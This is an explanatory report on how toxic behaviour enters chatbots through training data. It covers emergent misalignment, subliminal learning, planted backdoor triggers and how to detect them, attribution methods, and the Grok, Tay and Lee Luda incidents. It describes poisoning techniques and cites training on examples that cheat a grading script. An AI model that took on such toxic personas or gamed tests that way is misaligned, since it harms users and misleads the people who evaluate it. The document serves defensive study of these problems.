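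The meaning of the examples mattered more than the code in them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two comparisons from *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper by Betley's team, in which neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had the effect. A classifier that judges only the code cannot distinguish a lesson in computer security from an attempt to harm the user. The team also produced malicious answers by fine-tuning models on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

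### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All the wrong-answer datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder for reviewers to spot.

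The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one to see how the answers changed. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

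One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the malicious character. The model then adopts that character's other habits, including abuse.

Later work supports and extends this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken in misaligned models, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

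Emergent misalignment can therefore combine unintended and planted material. People wrote the stories about villains for human readers, but an attacker who supplies harmful but polite advice could bring out what the model learned from those stories. Ordinary human mistakes seem less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people wrote naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

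The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment varied by subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, 25% subtly wrong health answers were enough for mild misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75%. The toxic-persona feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the researchers still found no misalignment in behavioural tests. A developer with access to a model's internal activity could therefore get an early warning from a trial run. The effect was also easy to reverse in this experiment, since about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%.

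Wang and colleagues asked 44 questions chosen to reveal misalignment and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so these percentages are not response toxicity rates.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

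Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can learn violent tendencies from one another through training data that never refers to violence. Neither a toxicity classifier nor a human reviewer would find anything to flag in such data.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset and asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each. In one test, a student trained on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 19.9% when the researchers changed "You are Qwen" to "You are ChatGPT" and named OpenAI as its creator.

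The training method mattered too. The students learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For a table of weights W₀, the new weights are:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Training adjusts only the numbers in B and A, two narrow tables whose size depends on the rank r, and α sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but training at rank 8 adjusts only 65,536. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32 and the cat preference at rank 8. Both effects faded at very high ranks, and the students learned no such preferences when the researchers trained all the weights.

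Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested. But many companies use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues got consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher model. They trained it on random numbers, but left out of the training calculation those that would have pushed it away from the animal they wanted. The work is preliminary, and someone who only supplies data could not do exactly this, because it requires control over the training. Still, it means that even truly random text can change a model's preferences, depending on which parts the model learns from.

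Records of origin are the most practical protection against subliminal learning, because a developer can refuse text written by an unknown model. A trial run can also help if it resembles the real training. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks that came with an instruction to do whatever would pass the grading script. On their own, these examples left the model's rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, the same as before. When the researchers added clean examples until the cheating ones made up 20% of the data, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the prompt contained that instruction.

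The trial should therefore use the complete dataset and the same fine-tuning method as the final chatbot, and pair the test questions with each kind of instruction in the training data.

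## Deciding whether toxicity was unintended or planted

Screening misses some toxic text, so a developer may first learn of it when a released chatbot insults someone. An investigator then has to work backwards from the insult to find out whether anyone planted the text. The training data is only one possible source of the insult.

### Causes outside the training data

A chatbot's reply depends on its input as well as its training. The input usually includes system instructions, which the developer writes and users rarely see, along with earlier turns of the conversation and any posts or web pages the chatbot has retrieved. An investigator can test the effect of each part by saving the complete input, generating 100 replies to it, and then generating another 100 with each part removed in turn. If 40 of the 100 replies are toxic with an instruction and none are toxic without it, the instruction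 is at least part of the cause.

xAI ran experiments of this kind in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's input, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they made Grok echo hate speech from earlier in a thread instead of refusing.

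This is good evidence that the instructions triggered the replies, but it doesn't rule out the training data as a contributing cause. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Yet Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok used "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Grok must have learned the meme in training or picked it up from posts in its input. The experts Czopek consulted thought the instructions and the training material, which included posts from X, had probably both contributed.

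On 9 July, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, after several hours of trying to fix the problem through the instructions, he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). Both explanations are compatible with xAI's, because hateful training text can teach a model to write such replies, and an instruction or a leading question can then bring them out.

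Nothing in these accounts suggests that an attacker planted the text. But in June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and many responded with falsehoods. The people who posted those replies knew that a model might learn from them, so the replies fit the definition of planted content even though the developer had invited them.

A chatbot's instructions can also cause replies that look like the result of poisoning. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, but an investigator would also expect indiscriminate poisoning to produce the same content in reply to unrelated questions.

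If the toxic replies persist without any of these inputs, the investigator can give the same messages to earlier versions of the model. If the base model replies in the same way, the source is probably in pretraining. If the replies first appear after a particular fine-tuning run, that run's dataset is the most likely source, although fine-tuning can also bring out something the model learned earlier, as happens in emergent misalignment.

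### Comparing the pattern of toxic replies

The three kinds of toxicity tend to produce different patterns.

| | Unintended toxicity | Indiscriminate poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where toxic replies appear | Mostly on topics and groups that people abuse online | Across many topics, and especially after abusive messages | After the trigger, and rarely elsewhere |
| Effect of rewording the input | Usually gradual | Usually small | Often a sharp drop once the trigger is gone |
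| Other models trained on similar public text | Often toxic in the same places | Toxic only if they had the same planted data | Toxic only if they had the same planted data |
| What else could look like this | Either kind of planting | A dataset from an abusive forum | A name that people on a forum often abuse |

A backdoor has the clearest pattern, as Weeks and colleagues found with DD-BART, but it stays hidden until somebody tries the trigger. Indiscriminate poisoning is much easier to notice, but it is much harder to identify as deliberate because a developer who fine-tunes on posts from a rude forum gets roughly the same result.

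Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether a defender who has a model but not its training data can find a hidden trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best method was to insert each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and rank them by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, and instead produced strings that bypassed the model's safeguards in general.

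Testing the candidate triggers took about 3.6 million replies per model. It worked partly because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates and knew where in the prompt to place it. A real investigator would have neither advantage, and would have far more candidates to test if the trigger were several tokens long. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. They suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to manipulate as suspicious, but this is a weak clue because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

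Even after finding the trigger, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the toxicity was planted. A meaningless string that reliably produces insults is hard to explain without an attacker. In some of the ToxScreen models, however, the trigger is any mention of a particular famous person, whom the model then disparages. An investigator could discover this by asking about famous people, but a model trained on a forum full of that person's critics might behave the same way.

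### Evidence in the training data

An investigator with access to the data can look for patterns across many toxic examples, but each of the usual signs of planting also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the toxic examples | Why it suggests planting | How it could arise otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Most come from a few accounts | One attacker may run several accounts | A few very abusive people dominate the forum |
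| Most date from the same few days | An attacker may post everything at once | A football match or a scandal started a quarrel |
| The wording repeats | An attacker may copy one text or use a template | People repeat memes and slogans |
| A rare word nearly always precedes abuse | A backdoor depends on this pairing | The word names a person or group that the forum's members hate |

In text classification, a backdoor makes a program assign the wrong label, and an unusually strong correlation between a feature and a label can reveal it. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planted triggers correlated with their labels far more strongly than harmless features did. Filtering out examples with such correlations gave almost complete protection against attacks that insert a trigger into the text. Chatbot replies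 have no such labels, so an investigator has to use a toxicity classifier's judgments instead, some of which will be wrong.

An account's other posts can help show whether its toxic replies were planted. Someone who insults people all over a forum is probably just abusive, but an account that posts only insults, always in reply to the same odd word, has no obvious human audience and may be planting them. The best evidence of intent is often outside the dataset, such as a discussion in which people plan to teach a chatbot to be abusive.

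### Tracing a reply to its training examples

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made the model produce a toxic reply. The simplest approach is to search the training data for the reply's wording. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) shows a tool called OLMoTrace linking a model's text about trolling and stalking on internet forums to exact passages in its training data. Such a match proves that the training data contained those words, but not that the matched passage had much effect, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents.

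Finding no match in the training data doesn't rule out planted content. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give secret responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training text. They planted other text, optimised for this purpose, that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how the model would change if it had trained without a given example:

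influence of z on r = g(r)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here z is a training example and r is the toxic reply. The gradient g lists how quickly the loss on each text changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how sharply that loss rises as each combination of weights changes. A positive result means removing z would make the toxic reply less probable.

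Suppose a model has only two weights and H makes no difference. If the toxic reply's gradient is (3, 1) and a training insult's is (2, 1), the insult's influence is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1, or 7. A recipe with a gradient of (−1, 2) has an influence of −1, so removing the recipe would make the toxic reply slightly more probable.

Large models have billions of weights, which makes H far too big to calculate exactly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single example, which is a particular problem for planted text. If an attacker planted 200 similar insults and one were removed, the model would still learn the same thing from the other 199.

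Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether examples with high influence scores contain what the model learned. They trained models similar to GPT-2 with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, then checked whether three approximations of the formula could find those sentences. The top examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and model size. In earlier work they review, documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. These studies did not involve toxicity, but they suggest that a search for the source of an insult about a politician could return inoffensive articles about the same politician.

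Newer methods can do much better on fine-tuning data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 250 harmful examples into datasets of 5,000 and tried to trace the resulting harmful replies to them. In a second test, they planted 250 examples that began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with altered sentiment. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. About 5 in every 100 examples picked at random would be planted ones. The times come from a separate comparison on the same model.

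| Method | Harmful examples in top 100 | Backdoor examples in top 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.6 | 5.3 | 20.1 hours |
| LESS | 42.5 | 8.5 | 0.56 hours |
| RepT | 99.6 | 99.9 | 0.37 hours |

LESS compares compressed gradients. RepT, the researchers' own method, compares both the model's internal state at the end of each prompt and the gradient of that state at the start of the reply. These times are for LoRA fine-tuning. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, LESS took 140 hours and influence functions ran out of memory, but RepT still took less than half an hour.

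However, the test was easy in one respect, because the backdoor examples and the test prompts all began with "TY". A method that only finds similar text could have done very well. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, and added safe answers to toxic requests so that some of the ordinary examples resembled the unsafe ones.

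The attribution methods' scores fell sharply. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a method that compares internal representations dropped from 0.989 to 0.585, where 1 is perfect, and LESS dropped from 0.627 to 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, slipped from 0.827 to 0.817. Jiao and colleagues didn't test RepT, but it uses much the same information as the representation-based method and may have the same weakness. A classifier is therefore the better starting point for finding openly toxic examples. Attribution is more useful for examples that look harmless, because a classifier has nothing to detect in them.

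The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. The investigator fine-tunes one copy on the full dataset, one without the suspect batch, and one without a random batch of the same size. If the toxicity rate is about 8% with the full dataset and without the random batch, but 1% without the suspect batch, the suspect batch caused most of the toxicity. Running each version five times to allow for chance takes 15 runs, which is practical for a small fine-tuning dataset but not for pretraining. Testing each of 5,000 examples separately would take 5,000 runs, and Jiao and colleagues point out that even approximate versions of that test need hundreds.

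If retraining the chatbot without a batch of data stops the toxic replies, this shows that the batch caused them, but not whether an attacker planted it or ordinary users were just being rude.

### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels, and a model trained on these pictures was more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data classify the whole picture as "tennis ball".

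A detector that flags the hats has no clear basis for ignoring the tennis balls. Similarly, when a word usually precedes abuse in the training data, a chatbot developer has no clear way to tell whether someone planted that pattern or it arose unintentionally.

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. They write g(k) for the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The examples used for this measurement are left out of training, and the output measures how strongly the model favours the label each one has in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the difference that one more training example makes:

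s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a chatbot, the output could be the probability of an insult. Suppose that probability is 20% after a certain word when 50 training examples contain the word, and 21% when 51 do. The word's strength at 50 is then one percentage point. One more example containing a word such as "weekend" would barely change the probability.

The detector relies on the assumption that the trigger is stronger than any other feature in the same number of examples. The researchers argue that an effective backdoor has to take the output from low to high within a limited number of examples, so at some point each example must make a large difference. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one.

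To find the strongest feature without knowing what it was, the researchers trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each of eight attacks, usually on random halves of the dataset. They used these classifiers to estimate how each training image affected the model's output on every other image. A program then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, and the researchers generally removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups. In the first attack, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points.

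The assumption initially failed for one of the attacks. So many images had the trigger that half of them were enough to teach it to the model fully, and adding one more made no difference. The researchers solved this by training on random 30% subsets instead. They could see the problem because they knew which images they had planted, but a real investigator would not know this.

The detector would be hard to use on dialogue. If each fine-tuning run took an hour, 100,000 runs would take one machine more than 11 years. The strongest feature in a set of conversations could easily be a natural one, such as "thank you" before "you're welcome", or a hated politician's name before an insult. Indiscriminate poisoning may have no distinctive feature in the input.

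The argument behind the detector is more relevant because it explains why text alone may never reveal who planted what. But investigators often have more than the text. If they know who posted the examples and when, they can use assumptions about how people behave, such as that strangers rarely start attaching insults to the same obscure word in the same week.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind:

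odds of planting after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if planted ÷ chance if unintended)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that someone planted the toxic examples, then finds that most of them came from six new accounts. If this pattern appears in half of planted cases and 1% of unintended ones, it is 50 times more likely if the examples were planted. The odds become 50 to 20, or a probability of about 71%. That would justify examining everything else those accounts posted, but it is too uncertain for a public accusation.

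All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Odds before the evidence | Probability of planting if the evidence is 10 times likelier under planting | If it is 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 to 20 | 33% | 71% |
| 1 to 200 | 5% | 20% |

To estimate how often a pattern arises innocently, an investigator can look at comparable data that probably nobody has poisoned. For a suspicious word, the investigator could count how many of 1,000 other rare words precede abuse as often. The word is much weaker evidence if the investigator found it by searching through many others, because some innocent words will look suspicious by chance.

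Treating clues that have a common cause as independent is also risky. If the investigator counted the six accounts and the repeated phrasing as two independent clues, each 50 times more likely under planting, the probability of planting would rise to 99%. But one ordinary troll who pastes the same insult from several accounts would produce both clues.

### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the slurs and racial biases were present in Tay's training content.

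Some of Tay's offensive tweets may have had nothing to do with training. In many of them, Tay was repeating users' words after being told to "repeat after me", and it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay learned it. Tay was not repeating a user when it answered a question about whether the Holocaust had happened by saying it was made up, so it more likely learned that reply.

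There is strong evidence that users were trying to corrupt Tay, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from them in 16 hours. Both explanations could be right, because Tay's training content may have included the attackers' messages. Tay is therefore a good example of a coordinated attack, though it may not be one of data poisoning.

The case of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, is easier to judge. The startup Scatter Lab launched it at the end of 2020, and it gained more than 750,000 users in 20 days. It went offline after complaints that it abused sexual minorities and disabled people, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021).

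South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of the messaging app KakaoTalk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* (2021) explains that the chatbot selected its replies from 100 million stored messages by women in their twenties. Because each reply was a stored message, the company could have traced a hateful one simply by looking it up.

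The regulator also found that the people who wrote the messages could not have expected Scatter Lab to use them for a chatbot. This is very strong evidence against planting, because people can't be trying to influence a model if they don't know it will be trained on their messages.

Users probably didn't plant the abuse after the launch either. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said the chatbot would not learn immediately from its conversations and that people would first label what was acceptable, according to Choi's January 2021 report, *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy Following Sexual Harassment Allegations*. Some users did share ways to get sexual replies past the keyword filter. In one exchange Choi describes, a user asked the chatbot why it disliked lesbians, and it answered with disgust. The leading question helped prompt the reply, but the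 hostility most likely came from the private messages.

### When the answer matters

A developer can take a toxic chatbot offline and remove the examples responsible without knowing whether someone planted them, but the next steps depend more on the cause. If someone planted the text, the same accounts or supplier may have contributed other examples that look harmless, and the attacker may try again. If the toxicity was unintended, similar abuse is probably scattered through the rest of the source.

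Whether the toxicity was planted also affects who is responsible, and companies have an incentive to blame attackers. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the South Korean internet company Daum, argued that Scatter Lab was mainly at fault in Lee Luda's case because it should have filtered out hatred before the launch. His argument is convincing because the company had chosen the messages and decided to use them as replies. An attack would shift some blame from the developer to the attackers, but less if the developer had let strangers teach the chatbot without any checks.

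Scatter Lab has faced legal consequences mainly over privacy. The regulator fined it 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for misusing personal data. In June 2025 a Seoul court ruled in a class action over the same use of messages, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

If planted text came from a public dataset, other developers may have trained chatbots on it too. The investigator should warn them and the dataset's host before publishing a working trigger, because anyone who learns the trigger could use it on chatbots that are still running. Once those chatbots are safe, a company that blames an attack should publish its evidence, such as the number of accounts, the dates and the results of retraining. xAI named the instructions it blamed for Grok's replies and published its new ones, which let outsiders check at least part of its explanation.

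## Choosing how much toxic text to keep in pretraining

Developers who pretrain a model must choose which of billions of web pages to include, and companies that later fine-tune the model inherit that choice. Developers usually delete text that looks harmful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automatic filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, followed by safety training. But models trained on little abusive text are worse at recognising abuse, and some researchers think they are also harder to make polite.

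### How much toxic text web datasets contain

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined two early datasets, each containing about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3% of WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and to 2.1% of OpenWebText, a public imitation. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums, but GPT-2's training data still included at least 40,000 documents shared on The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined, and 4,000 shared on WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

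Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three newer sources: Common Crawl, a huge archive of raw web pages, and C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered datasets made from it.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Spread misinformation or extreme ideology | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
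| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Promote illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Promote self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Discuss such subjects without promoting harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Hateful and violent pages, which most resemble toxic replies, are a small part of the total. GPT-4o caught only 61% of them in a test, so the true share may be higher. A filter that works by subject would also delete pages that discuss harmful subjects responsibly, such as news reports and advice on preventing suicide. FineWeb has nearly three of these for every page that promotes harm (last row).

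In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) looked for extremist and hateful text in Dolma, an open dataset whose makers had already filtered it for toxicity. Language models picked out candidates from 200,000 documents. An expert read 30 of the candidates and found extremism or hate speech in 16. The researchers estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains such text. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, so about 2.5 million would contain it, or 250,000 if the estimate is ten times too high.

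Blocking a few notorious sites such as the forum Kiwi Farms takes little effort and seems worthwhile. Five documents in the sample came from Kiwi Farms, and each sampled document represents about 25,000 in the full dataset, which suggests that Dolma contains roughly 125,000 pages from the forum. Nikolaev and Mattheis think that blocking websites would help only a little, because the documents the expert confirmed all came from different sites.

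### The case for removal

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at different cutoffs. Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text.

Safety measures during pretraining can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave several models with 1.7 billion parameters the same safety training after pretraining, and all of them then refused nearly every harmful request. After further fine-tuning on school maths problems, a model pretrained on ordinary web text fulfilled 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for one whose pretraining had included several safety measures. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports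 that such measures work best when introduced at the start of pretraining or after the first 20% of it.

However, removal alone did not produce this improvement. The table shows what happened as Maini and colleagues added each measure.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled after the maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
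| With refusals of harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags in unsafe text as well | 8.4% |

In one rewritten example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The warning tags helped because the program could avoid wordings that made a tag likely to come next.

Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text did worse because it had never learned to respond to anything unsafe. It may also have been weaker because the safest text covers fewer subjects. These tests measured whether models helped with harmful requests, such as fraud and hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about insults and prejudice.

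*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also rewrites toxic text instead of deleting it. A small model trained on toxic text identifies the words that the rewriting model should avoid. The paper reports that this reduces toxicity in both the dataset and the models trained on it, while preserving most of the text's original meaning.

Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, but that filtering did not seem to do the same for toxicity. This is probably because a model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure it has never read, but can form an insult like "You are hopeless" from common words.

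### What removal costs

Longpre and colleagues also tested their models on questions about subjects such as science and books. The table compares each filtered version of C4 with the full dataset.

| Perspective score above which they removed text | Data kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
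| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Some of this loss may come from having less data. But removing the *least* toxic 8% instead raised performance by 1.7%, so the toxic documents evidently contained something useful. Books, for example, are well written but often contain swearing and sex. Removing books from another dataset, the Pile, reduced toxic output by 6.2% but also made the model 1.3% worse at detecting toxicity.

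Stricter toxicity filters also made models worse at detecting abuse, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The best detectors were pretrained on data with the least toxic text removed. This is a serious drawback for a chatbot, which has to recognise a user's hateful remark to avoid agreeing with it.

Filtering can also remove harmless text by minority writers, because classifiers wrongly flag some dialects more often than others. A model trained on little text in a dialect may misunderstand its speakers, even if it never produces insults about them. *RealToxicityPrompts* warned that filtering with Perspective could leave less text by African American authors in the data and make models work less well for non-White users. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) raised a similar concern, and later researchers cite it as evidence that less diverse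 training data can amplify social bias.

### Keeping toxic text and steering away from it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same amount of text from C4 and added different amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. The differences between the models therefore can't be explained by a loss of clean text.

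Their argument is geometric. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space, so that points further along it represent more toxic text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, which means that the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

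entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are arrows of length 1 pointing in the two concepts' directions. Their product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

Suppose the arrows for toxicity and medical advice are 60 degrees apart, so their overlap is 0.5. Moving a point two units away from toxicity also moves it one unit away from medical advice, which might make the model's medical answers worse. If the arrows are 85 degrees apart, the same move shifts the point only 0.17 units away from medical advice.

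In a tiny model with 12 patterns in four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less so when the researchers added more examples of them. Li and colleagues expected toxicity to behave the same way in OLMo. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads were especially accurate. This supports the geometric explanation only indirectly, because they did not measure how entangled toxicity was in OLMo.

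The researchers then steered the models. While a model was writing, they shifted the activity of its 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity:

new activity = old activity − strength × toxicity direction

Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. One set came from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, and the other from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which contains openings of web texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result for the model trained without 4chan text first, then for the model trained with 10%.

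| Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, web prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Its advantage is less clear with stronger steering, because this damaged its language more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts but slightly more toxic on web prompts.

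Preference training also worked better on the model with 10% 4chan text. It lowered toxicity to 27.45 on ToxiGen prompts and 13.02 on web prompts, compared with 38.86 and 29.67 for the clean model. Fine-tuning on example answers gave the 10% model only a small advantage.

Before steering, adding 4chan text had little effect on the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% and fell back to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would give about 25%, so these small models may have been too weak to show much harm. Li and colleagues used loss, not MMLU, to measure how much steering degraded the models.

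Pretraining on about 10% 4chan text gave the lowest toxicity after steering. The researchers tested 25% only to make sure they would find the best share, and they don't recommend it. They advise developers to find their own best share by experiment. The study is good evidence that deleting all toxic text can be a mistake, but not that every developer should add 4chan to their data. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can turn off the steering and get a chatbot more toxic than one trained on clean text.

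### Learning to recognise abuse without producing it

A developer can also keep toxic text but change what the model learns from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence of the training text with Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned which sentences tend to follow each marker. They then gave the model the "good" marker when generating text.

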